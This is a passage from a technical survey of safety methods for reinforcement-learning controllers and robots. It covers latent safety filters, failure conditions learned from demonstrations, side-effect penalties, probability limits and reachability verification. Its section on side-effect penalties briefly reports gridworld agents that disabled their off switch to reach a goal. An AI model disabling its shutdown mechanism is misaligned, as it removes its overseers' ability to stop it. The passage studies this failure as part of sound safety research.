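In a harder simulation, an arm had to pick up a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so requiring a minimum distance from them would have been wrong. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Similarly, the braking car has crashed at (−1, 1), while at (2, 3) it has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it.

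Nakamura and colleagues then ran 50 trials with each controller. The comparison filter blocks any action whose estimated risk of failure exceeds a limit.

| Controller | Lifted the green block safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Same policy, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Same policy, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
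| Same policy, latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

For the real bag of Skittles, the researchers recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. They also deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, which taught it to lift the bag by the closed end. That policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those it lost a single sweet. This is a clear improvement, but with so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be as high as about one in two.

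### How errors reach the safe set

A latent filter covers only the harms that someone labelled. If the labels mark only spills, the filter does not warn about a bag that tears without spilling anything.

Mistakes by the classifier also spread to states that it labels correctly. Suppose the braking car's classifier labels both a car touching the wall and a car one cell inside it as safe. It still correctly labels (2, 3) as not yet a failure. But full braking from (2, 3) ends one cell inside the wall, so the value function now wrongly puts both (2, 3) and (0, 2) in the safe set. The backup policy can make this worse because it picks the action with the highest value, so it tends to head for states whose value the network overestimates.

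The latent state may also lack the information needed to determine whether a failure has occurred. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) identifies the presence of this information as a central assumption of the approach. If the encoder maps an open bag and a sealed one to the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, and it will either allow a spill or block a harmless lift. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how cautious a filter has to be when different situations share a latent state. It also compares using the failure labels in a classifier added afterwards, in the training of the world model itself, and in a separate encoder.

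Learned filters can also fail in states unlike their training data. The Skittles filter still worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder could match bags that looked similar, but that the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. Missing data can instead make a filter too cautious. When the simulated car's training data contained no right turns, the filter labelled states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape.

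### Noticing that the world model is wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery patch to a similar car simulation. On the patch, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in any of the 1,500 training runs. One existing safeguard treats disagreement between the predictions of an ensemble of networks as a warning. The predictions were wrong but kept agreeing, and the car crashed. Another safeguard, which compares the value network's output with its training target, reacted too late because both numbers came from the same faulty model.

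Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next image. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V in that region. On the slippery patch, the error rose immediately and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also tested a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs that replayed recorded throws. When the world model received images that were 10 steps old, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters.

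The method can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, and its guarantee is loose. With the settings used for the simulated arm, the guarantee is that in at least 95% of runs, the share of steps where the prediction error exceeds the radius is at most 0.3 plus 17 divided by the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, that is 47%. The guarantee also assumes that runs resemble the calibration data, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. Even when the region contains the true latent state, the V for that state still comes from the faulty model.

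*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) accounts for uncertainty earlier by modeling disturbances in the latent space, so that the filter doesn't rely on a single predicted future.

### Naming the failure in words

The original filter needs a new value function for every new failure condition. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by letting a user supply an image of the failure while the robot is running. A state counts as a failure if its similarity to the image exceeds a calibrated threshold.

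Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, used sentences such as "avoid the milk box" to specify failure conditions for a safety filter. A pretrained robot-control model called π0.5 combines the sentence, the camera images and the robot's joint positions into one latent state, so the same scene can have different safety values under different sentences. They compared this filter with separate filters, each trained for one condition, in 50 simulated scenes per task.

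| Task and measure | No filter | Separate filters | Language filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Moving a block: task completed | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: grasped only the right blocks | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 34% | 52% |

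The language filter worked well in the stacking task, where the conditions differ only in which block they name. In the wiping task, it stopped nearly all the useful work and still allowed collisions in most runs.

The filter responded to the sentence. When a controller drove the arm towards an object in the block-moving task, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and touched a permitted one in 74%. With objects that were new to the filter, these figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones.

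However, the sentence only selected a failure condition. Tabbara and colleagues still wrote h by hand, as the distance in the simulator between the robot and the named object. To enforce "don't spill anything", a system would need to recognise a spill given only those words. They tested 11 vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 250 images of failures and 250 of safe situations. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy, recognising 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% of the failures but also labelled 64.4% of the safe images as failures. Newer models may do better, but a failure condition that misses over 40% of failures would include many of them in the safe set.

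### Moving a filter to another robot

The same hand movement can make one robot's elbow miss a bottle and another's hit it. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) therefore gave the filter a description of every link in the robot's arms, including each link's position and velocity. This lets one network control arms with different numbers of joints. Using five tasks and five simulated two-armed robots, they trained the filter on four robots at a time and tested it on all five.

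Without a filter, the robots hit an added obstacle in 64.1% of runs on average. The filter reduced this to 39.8% on robots it had trained on and 49.8% on the one left out of training. However, for a robot called Piper, the filter lowered the collision rate from 51.6% to 29.3% when Piper was in the training set, but raised it to 56.0% when Piper was left out. A designer therefore can't assume that a filter trained only on other robots will do no harm.

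The high remaining rates may partly come from the discount. The controller makes 25 decisions a second with γ = 0.9, so a collision one second away has a weight of only about 7% in the safety value. The filter also takes 73 milliseconds per decision on the test hardware, while each control step lasts 40, so it is too slow for a real arm, although a simulation can be paused until each decision is ready.

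### Inferring the condition from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning derives constraints from demonstrations by people who already behave safely. If a behaviour would have earned a high reward but the demonstrators avoided it, the algorithm infers that a constraint forbids it.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that safe demonstrations can't separate failures from irrecoverable states. A driver who never hits the wall in the braking problem never enters (−1, 1), but never enters (2, 3) either. The demonstrations fit the rule "don't hit the wall" and the rule "don't hit the wall or enter (2, 3)" equally well. An ideal algorithm returns the larger set, because it scores each state by

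c(s) = log(how often an unrestricted learner visits s / how often the demonstrator visits s)

This score is infinite wherever the demonstrator never goes. The result is useful for the same car because a shield needs to block irrecoverable states anyway. But the proof assumes that the demonstrator sometimes visits every viable state. The cautious driver never exceeds speed 1, so the algorithm would also forbid (5, 2), which is viable. Demonstrations of many different tasks reduce this problem. Qadri and colleagues used about 200 pairs of start and goal positions in their experiments and still attribute errors in the learned sets to gaps in coverage.

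The learned set also depends on the demonstrator's brakes. A car that can reduce its speed by 2 per step can stop safely from (2, 3), so a set learned from the original car would restrict this car needlessly. A set learned from the car with stronger brakes doesn't contain (2, 3). If a designer treated every state outside that set as safe for the original car, the original car could crash. The designer has to use the learned set as a failure set and repeat the backward calculation with the weaker brakes.

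Qadri and colleagues argue that even this can make the less agile robot too cautious, but that doesn't follow if the two robots differ only in which actions they can take. The more agile robot could copy any route the less agile one uses to avoid failure, so no such route enters the forbidden set. Qadri and colleagues also propose learning a forbidden set from each of several robots of differing agility and keeping only the states that appear in every set, which would come closer to the true failure set.

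### Learning from records with few violations

The Skittles filter learned from 150 recorded spills, but recording 150 car crashes would be too dangerous. Safe records can also mislead an algorithm that counts every recorded state as safe. If a supervisor stops the robot just before each collision, the recording ends in a state like (2, 3) without a failure, and the algorithm wrongly learns that (2, 3) is safe.

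Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, deal with this by generating the missing failures:

1. A language model receives a description of the state variables and the safety rule, and writes a function that labels states as unsafe. Its instructions are to be stricter than the rule.
2. The function has to flag every one of up to 100 recorded violations, and the share of safe records it flags has to stay within a set range. Otherwise, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
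3. Several models of the dynamics, trained on the records, simulate short continuations from recorded states. The method keeps the continuations that contain a violation.
4. An existing learning method uses these invented failures to learn its safety value function, taking the worst of the models' predictions.

The strict failure function in step 1 shortens the simulations. If the function counts d below 1 as a failure, the braking car at (2, 3) fails after one step of full braking instead of two. Prediction errors build up with every simulated step, so shorter simulations are more reliable.

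Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from the records for 17 simulated tasks, except for 100 unsafe samples per task, which they kept to check the function. FISOR, the offline method from the earlier comparison, then met the safety limit in none of the tasks, but with the invented failures it met the limit in 15. Two other methods improved from 2 tasks to 8 and from 1 task to 12.

The improvement came with a large drop in performance, as FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on a normalised scale. Its average cost fell from 10.7 to 0.6 times the limit of 10 units per run, so the agents still incurred about 6 units per run on average. Using DeepSeek R1 as the language model gave less safe results than using o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method needs named state variables that a program can test, so in this form it can't learn what a spill looks like. Xue and colleagues leave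 images to future work.

### Writing rules about detected objects

For some harms, a designer can write the rule by hand and learn only how to find the objects it mentions. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, trained a detector to locate safety-relevant objects in images and then applied a proved rule to the positions. For a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle, the rule permits acceleration a during the next T seconds only if

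2B(D − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

Here D is the measured distance, v the speed, B the maximum braking and ε an allowance for detection error. For the car with a half-second delay in the earlier stopping-distance table, this gives the same 50 m, plus ε.

In the test problems, the agent never violated a safety condition during training and still learned to earn rewards from the full image. People had to label only the objects that matter for safety.

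The proof assumes that every detected position is within ε of the true one. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that no method could verify this for an object detector, and that they had no strong evidence that such errors account for all the ways detectors fail. The proof doesn't cover a detector that misses a pedestrian, for example. The approach also suits collisions better than spills, because the positions of a gripper and a bag don't show whether the contents are about to fall out. Its advantage over a latent filter is that an investigator can inspect the rule, the detector and the model of motion separately after an accident.

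### Penalising lost options

All of these methods need somebody to indicate what counts as failure, at least indirectly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to do without this. Their agent loses reward when its actions make states unreachable that would otherwise have stayed reachable. At each step it receives

reward − β · d(s; s′)

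where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison and β sets the size of the penalty. The reachability R(x; y) is the expected value of γᵣᴺ under the best policy for getting from x to y, where N is the number of steps this takes and γᵣ is a discount factor. If y is unreachable, R is 0. With γᵣ = 1, R is the probability of ever getting there. The relative reachability penalty is then

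d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max{ R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 }

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. The penalty counts only losses of reachability, so making new states reachable does not add to it.

Suppose that for the braking car, doing nothing means holding its speed, and γᵣ = 1. From (5, 2), doing nothing leads to (3, 2), from which the car can still reach ten states without crashing, counting (3, 2) itself. Accelerating to (2, 3) makes nine of those states unreachable, and braking to (4, 1) makes two unreachable. The penalty for accelerating, the fatal action, is therefore 4.5 times the penalty for braking, even though the agent was never told to avoid walls.

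Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, and a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. An agent without a penalty took the short route. So did an agent whose penalty depended only on whether it could get back to the baseline state, because both pushes made that impossible and so received the same penalty. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route, and its average score over 20 runs was close to the maximum.

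This success depends on the baseline, and two natural choices caused new problems.

| Baseline | Compared with | Problem in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saved a vase for a reward, then put it back on the belt to break |
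| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Neither problem |

The starting-state baseline penalises the agent for every irreversible change, including changes other people make, so the agent interferes with what they do. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps being penalised for the intact vase until it undoes the rescue. This second problem disappears when only permanent losses are penalised (γᵣ = 1).

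Stepwise inaction penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. By itself, it would miss delayed harm, such as when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that drops it two steps later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen if the agent did nothing after the action with what would happen if it had skipped the action too.

As with the earlier crash penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any damage, which Krakovna and colleagues intend. A strict ban on irreversible change would stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette, while a well-chosen penalty weight β lets it break the eggs but not a vase. Choosing β is difficult, though. In their experiments, they picked the value that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted, and a designer who can't list the failures has no such score.

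Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the off switch so that they could reach their goal. Agents penalized for any change in options, including gains, left the switch alone, but this penalty also discourages useful changes. Temporary harm is also a problem, because with γᵣ = 1 an agent may receive no penalty for frightening a bystander who later calms down.

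The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in small problems. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states and giving more weight to those that people care about, which would again require human judgement.

The stepwise baseline also fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel always leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The braking car is an even worse case. If it holds its speed from (5, 2), it passes through (3, 2) and (1, 2) and hits the wall at (−1, 2). Its penalty is zero at every step because it did exactly what the baseline did. Krakovna and colleagues propose a better default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that this is hard to define without knowing the task.

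## Choosing between a guarantee and a probability limit

A failure condition, whether an engineer wrote it or a network learned it, does not specify how often failure is allowed. Suppose each brake command in the car example has a one-in-a-million chance of having no effect. Any policy that sets the car moving could then crash, because every command could fail until the car reaches the wall. Only a parked car can guarantee that no run fails. To let the car move, the designer must either assume that the brakes always work or set a limit on the probability of failure.

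### Three strengths of claim

| Claim | In symbols | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| No reachable failure | R ∩ F = ∅ | No failure in any run that the environment assumptions allow |
| Limited probability | Pr(failure within k steps) ≤ p | Failure in a share p of runs, however bad each failure is |
| Limited expected cost | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b | Any mixture of runs whose average cost is within the budget b |

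The third claim belongs to the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost signal, c, to the usual reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the framework's popularity to cost having the same mathematical structure as reward, which lets learning algorithms handle both in the same way.

An average cost can hide rare crashes, as Li and colleagues pointed out, and it makes minor and severe harms interchangeable. Suppose a delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for scraping a wall and 100 for hitting a person, with an average budget of 1 per run. A robot that scrapes a wall once in every run meets the budget, and so does one that hits a person in one run out of a hundred and otherwise drives perfectly.

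Discounting makes this worse. If a crash has a cost of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the budget is 0.01, a car can crash in every run and still meet the budget, as long as it crashes at step 44 or later, because 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097.

Averaging over time has a similar flaw. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability that a whole run is safe with the average probability of being safe at each step, which it describes as a necessary but not sufficient condition for safety. For example, if a robot bumps into something exactly once in every 100-step run, 99% of its steps are safe even though every run includes a collision.

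A cost budget limits the probability of failure if each step in the failure set costs 1 and there is no discount. The probability that a run fails at least once can't exceed the expected number of failed steps, so a budget of 0.01 keeps it to 1% or less. But the budget can be much too strict. A robot that falls over in 1% of runs meets the 1% limit, but if it then lies on the ground for 50 steps, its expected cost is 0.5, which is 50 times the budget.

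A budget guarantees less when future costs are discounted. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the difference. By this formula, a budget meant to limit the probability of failure to 1% over 500 steps only guarantees a limit of about 30% when the discount factor γ is 0.99. A designer can correct for this by making the budget 30 times smaller.

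The paper's experiments on a humanoid robot and a drone used a discounted cost, because learning tended to stall when the probability limit was used directly. This may be because knowing only that a run failed gives the algorithm little information about which action to change. The paper's method violated the safety conditions less often than an ordinary learning algorithm did. But the experiments didn't meet some of the conditions of the proofs, including the number of runs per update, so the proved guarantee doesn't apply to these results.

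A designer who wants to use a budget but rule out occasional disasters can require every run to stay within the budget. The remaining budget then becomes a state variable, like the countdown in the gearbox example, and failure is any state where it is below 0. With a budget of 1, the delivery robot may scrape one wall per run but may never hit a person.

### Why the horizon must be stated

If a controller has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing at each step, regardless of what happened before, its chance of failing at least once in k steps is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ᵏ. The drone policy that Mestres and colleagues trained makes 100 decisions a second, so this risk would build up quickly.

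| Steps | Time at 100 steps per second | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | about 17 minutes | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | about 2.8 hours | 99.995% |

A failure probability of 1% is meaningless without the number of steps it covers. To keep the total at 1% over 100,000 steps, the chance of failure at each step has to be about 1 in 10 million.

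Risk builds up like this only if the agent keeps taking it. Suppose the cautious braking car's brakes fail to respond to 1% of commands. The car needs them only once, on its ninth step, when it has reached the wall. Its failure probability is 0 for horizons of up to eight steps and 1% for any longer horizon, including an unlimited one.

### Calculating the probability

Let P(s, s′) be the probability that the closed loop moves from s to s′ in one step, and let fₖ(s) be the probability of reaching a failure from s within k steps. Then:

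- fₖ(s) = 1 if s is a failure
- fₖ(s) = 0 if s is not a failure and k = 0
- fₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) fₖ₋₁(s′) otherwise, summed over all next states s′

For example, a car might have three states: normal, skidding and crashed. A normal car stays normal with probability 0.99 and starts to skid with probability 0.01. A skidding car recovers with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1.

| Steps k | From normal | From skidding |
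|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.00199 | 0.1009 |

Each row uses only the row above it. For example, the value from normal at k = 3 is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199. If the table is continued, the value from normal rises to about 9.4% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000.

If the agent can still choose its actions, always taking the one least likely to lead to failure gives the lowest failure probability any policy can achieve. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this minimum for properties such as not reaching an unsafe position within 30 steps. It's worth computing before training, because if the minimum is 2%, no amount of training will meet a 1% limit.

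### From single states to regions

A real controller has continuous states, so even a small region of starting states contains infinitely many of them. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by grouping states into boxes, each defined by an interval for every state variable. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, works as follows:

1. Cover the starting region with boxes.
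2. Split each box into pieces in which the network always picks the same action. If bounds on the network's output don't settle which action it picks in a piece, cut the piece in half and try again.
3. For each piece, compute a new box that contains every state the action could lead to. If the action can go wrong, compute a box for each possible outcome and attach its probability.
4. Repeat for k steps. Count a whole box as a failure if it contains even one failure state.
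5. Apply the recursion to the boxes. Where a box has several pieces, use the piece with the highest failure probability.

The result is a sound upper bound on the true failure probability from any state in a starting box. Every real run passes through some sequence of these boxes. The real state could be in any of the pieces, so the calculation uses the worst one. The oversized boxes in steps 3 and 4 can add failures that would never happen, but they can't remove any that would.

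The bound may be far too high for the same reason. The calculation can assume that the car is in the left-hand piece of a box at one step, and at the next step that it is somewhere it could only have reached from the right-hand piece. It then adds up risks that no single car would face together.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard balancing problems: cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and a pendulum that the controller turns about its pivot. Each action had a 20% chance of being carried out twice. They could check seven steps, which took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 boxes for the pendulum, and about 30 minutes and 75,000 boxes for cart-pole. In the standard version of cart-pole, seven steps last 0.14 seconds. For some starting regions of the pendulum, the bound on the probability of failure was 0, so failure within seven steps was impossible.

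In 2022, Bacci and Parker extended the method to policies that choose their actions at random. Within one box, the probability of braking might vary from 0.7 to 0.9 depending on the exact state, so they gave each transition an interval of probabilities, which produces an interval Markov decision process. The recursion uses whichever values in the intervals make failure most likely, so the result is still a sound upper bound. The algorithm splits boxes until the intervals are narrow enough to keep the bound from being too loose.

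The bounds depended heavily on how the algorithm grouped the states. The table gives the lowest and highest bounds for each test across different settings.

| Test | Steps | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing, larger starting region | 20 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Cruise control behind another car | 7 | 0.031 | 0.62 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

In the ball test, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 0.63 with rectangular boxes and 0 with octagons, and their running times differed by three minutes. A high upper bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is dangerous. The horizons were typically the longest the method could handle in three hours.

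### Longer horizons with discrete states

Discrete states don't need to be grouped. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) start from one state, compute the network's action probabilities there, add every state that could follow, and repeat for each new state. They then pass the resulting chain to Storm, a program that calculates the probability of reaching a given set of states. The method only uses the network's outputs, so the network can be any size. The horizon can also be unlimited. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses Storm similarly.

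Checking only the network's most probable action in each state is a shortcut that can produce a badly wrong answer. One of their tests used a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, in which a player climbs a wall and has to avoid falling objects. The calculated probability of a collision was 0 with the shortcut, but 1 when the checker included every action the policy might choose. With an unlimited horizon, even a rarely chosen bad action can eventually make failure certain. The full calculation covered 40,960 states and took about 22 minutes, compared with under three minutes for the shortcut.

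These methods assume that the transition probabilities are known. *RECREG* (2026) instead estimates them from data and uses the estimates to calculate the failure probability, with an error margin and a confidence level. The error can grow with the horizon. If the estimated probabilities could misplace the car 0.1% of the time at each step, the calculated risk over 100 steps could be off by up to 10 percentage points.

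### What trials without a failure can show

A developer can also run the finished policy many times and count the failures. This requires no model, but seeing no failures doesn't mean that the probability is zero. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If p were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%, so the developer can be 95% confident that p is at most 3/n. To show at this confidence level that p is at most one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. At 10 seconds each, these would take a single robot almost a year.

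The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out that the standard formula for a confidence interval breaks down when there are no failures, giving a range from 0 to 0 even after a single trial. They look at what prior information can contribute in such cases. A good record with an earlier version of a controller might justify a lower figure than 3/n, but only if the new version behaves similarly.

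A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the policy, the trial count restarts at zero, because the earlier trials tested a different policy. Repeated attempts also make a false pass more likely. A policy with a failure probability of exactly 3/n has a 5% chance of passing n trials, but if a developer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

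For rare, severe harms, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. Demonstrating Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' limit of one death per billion hours by driving alone would take three billion hours without a death. A fleet of 100,000 cars driving day and night would need more than three years, with no change to the software. Guided search can find failures with far fewer trials, but a search that finds nothing doesn't give the 3/n bound, because it doesn't sample its trials from normal use.

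### Where the probabilities come from

Every probability claim depends on how often the agent meets each situation, a distribution engineers call the operational profile. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, used one to combine proofs with statistics for an underwater robot that docks in a cage. They divided the starting positions into small regions and calculated everywhere the robot could go from each one, allowing for sensor error. They weighted the results by how often the robot starts in each region. With 500 sampled starting states, this gave a more pessimistic estimate than ordinary simulation, because a region counted as a failure if any path from it might touch the cage.

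Suppose a proof covers every starting region except the water beside the cage, where the robot begins 5% of its missions. The robot's failure probability is then at most 5%. If a new operator launches it from there in 20% of missions, the limit rises to 20%, even though the policy and the proof have not changed.

The environment can also change. If the three-state car's chance of starting to skid rises from 1% to 5% in winter, its failure probability over 100 steps rises from 9.4% to about 38%. To account for this, the skid probability can be specified as an interval, as Bacci and Parker did for the policy's choices. With an interval of 1% to 5%, the failure probability is at most about 38%, a limit that holds all year but is much weaker than the 9.4% for summer. Marzari and colleagues list changing environments and rare failures over long horizons among the open problems.

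### The case for each kind of claim

A guarantee doesn't require anyone to know how often each input occurs. This is especially useful if somebody is trying to make the agent fail, because an attacker who finds a one-in-a-million input can repeat it at will.

Guarantees are also easier to enforce one step at a time. If a shield blocks every action that could lead out of the viable states, no run can fail. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that limiting the risk of each action doesn't necessarily keep the total failure probability under a limit. One common kind of shield allows any action that raises the lowest achievable failure probability by no more than a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.1, 50 such actions in a row could raise a risk of 0.1% to nearly 12%.

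They also proved that no shield can enforce a probability limit without interfering with some policy that meets it. Suppose a car is equally likely to arrive at either of two junctions, each with a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut at only one of the junctions meets the limit. A shield that never interferes with such policies has to allow both shortcuts, so it also allows a policy that takes the shortcut at whichever junction the car reaches and always crashes. The shield can't distinguish between these policies because its only input is the junction that the car has reached.

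The main argument against guarantees is that they're often unattainable, as with the brakes that fail to respond to one command in a million. A strict shield blocks any action with even a tiny chance of failure, so it may block nearly every action. Wachi and colleagues also note that policies usually earn less reward when their constraints must hold with certainty.

A guarantee and a probability limit are less distinct than they sound, because the assumptions behind a guarantee can fail. Suppose a proof shows that a car never hits the wall on roads with a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, and one trip in a thousand includes a more slippery road. The proof then supports a probability limit of 0.1% per trip, which depends on an estimate of how often roads are slippery. The advantage of the proof is that this estimate concerns only the roads, not the behaviour of a neural network.

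### Choosing the limit

Choosing an acceptable p is a judgment, but a designer can calculate how many failures a proposed value would allow. A fleet of 1,000 delivery robots making 100 trips a day each makes 36.5 million trips a year. If p is one in a million per trip, about 37 of those trips will fail. That may be acceptable if failure means a dropped parcel, but not if it means an injured child. Each kind of harm therefore needs its own limit, because a single cost budget would allow more injuries if fewer parcels were dropped.

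Airliner certification usually limits system failures that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion flight hours. Research papers often use much looser limits, such as the 10% in one of Heck and colleagues' examples, but these are meant to illustrate a method, not to set standards for real machines.

The available evidence also has to support the limit. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can claim a failure rate of at most one in a thousand, but not one in a million. To claim a lower rate without running millions more trials, the developer can split the problem. For the braking car, a proof could show that the policy never crashes while the brakes work, and the manufacturer's tests could provide the probability that the brakes fail. If the brakes ignore at most one command in a million and the car needs them once per trip, its failure probability is at most one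 in a million per trip.

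## Checking that a trained policy never reaches failure

Listing every reachable state works for the braking car but not for a network that flies a drone, so a verification program has to reason about whole regions of states at once. Engineers use such programs to check whether any input in a given region makes the network choose a forbidden action, and whether any run of the closed loop from an allowed state can ever reach a failure. Safety depends on the second check, but most of the mature software performs only the first.

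### One decision or a whole run

A single-decision check requires the network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, but not a model of the environment. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle directly in front of it. The input region contains every sensor reading that noise could produce in that situation, and the check passes if the network never gives "forward" the highest score for any of those readings.

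A policy can pass such a check everywhere and still fail, as the hurried braking policy does. Its decisions near the wall are all correct, and its mistake is to accelerate earlier, at (5, 2). A rule against leaving the viable states would have caught this, but writing that rule requires doing the backward calculation first.

A policy can also fail a single-decision check and still be safe. If the cautious policy wrongly held its speed at (3, 3), the error would do no harm, because the car never reaches that state.

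### Following a set of states forward

Forward reachability computes, for each step, a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in and possibly some that it couldn't. The simplest sets are intervals, and Landers and Doryab give the rules for passing them through a network. If an activation function never decreases, its values at the two ends of the input interval are the ends of the output interval. For a weighted sum, the lower end is the sum of the smallest values of each term, and the upper end is the sum of the largest.

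For example, a controller might have a single neuron that computes ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The control is u = −0.5 · ReLU(x), the next state is x + u, and failure means that x is below 0. The system starts in [1, 2], so each step halves x.

| Step | True states | Interval calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |

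In the first step, x is in [1, 2] and u is in [−1, −0.5], so adding the endpoints gives [0, 1.5]. In the second step, x is in [0, 1.5] and u is in [−0.75, 0], which gives [−0.75, 1.5]. The system never fails, but the calculation can't prove it because intervals record the range of each quantity but not how the quantities depend on each other. The value −0.75 comes from combining x = 0 with u = −0.75, but the controller only produces that u when x = 1.5.

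The computed set is an over-approximation, so there are three possible results:

- If every computed set misses the failure set, no run can fail within the horizon.
- If a computed set partly overlaps the failure set, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that no run reaches.
- If a whole computed set lies inside the failure set, every run fails.

### Tighter bounds and smaller pieces

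Tracking the dependence on x can shrink the over-approximation. In the example, x is always positive, so ReLU(x) equals x and the next state is exactly 0.5x. Substituting 0.5x before taking the range gives the true sets at every step.

This becomes harder when the neuron's input can have either sign. Suppose x starts in [−1, 2]. A linear relaxation encloses ReLU(x) between two straight lines, x below and (2/3)(x + 1) above. The next state is then between (2x − 1)/3 and 0.5x, so it lies in [−1, 1], which is the true range. Plain intervals give [−2, 2].

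The lower line could also be αx for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the upper bound on the next state would be 2 instead of 1. In a large network, every neuron that might be on or off has its own α. The widely used program α,β-CROWN, named partly after this α, searches for good values automatically.

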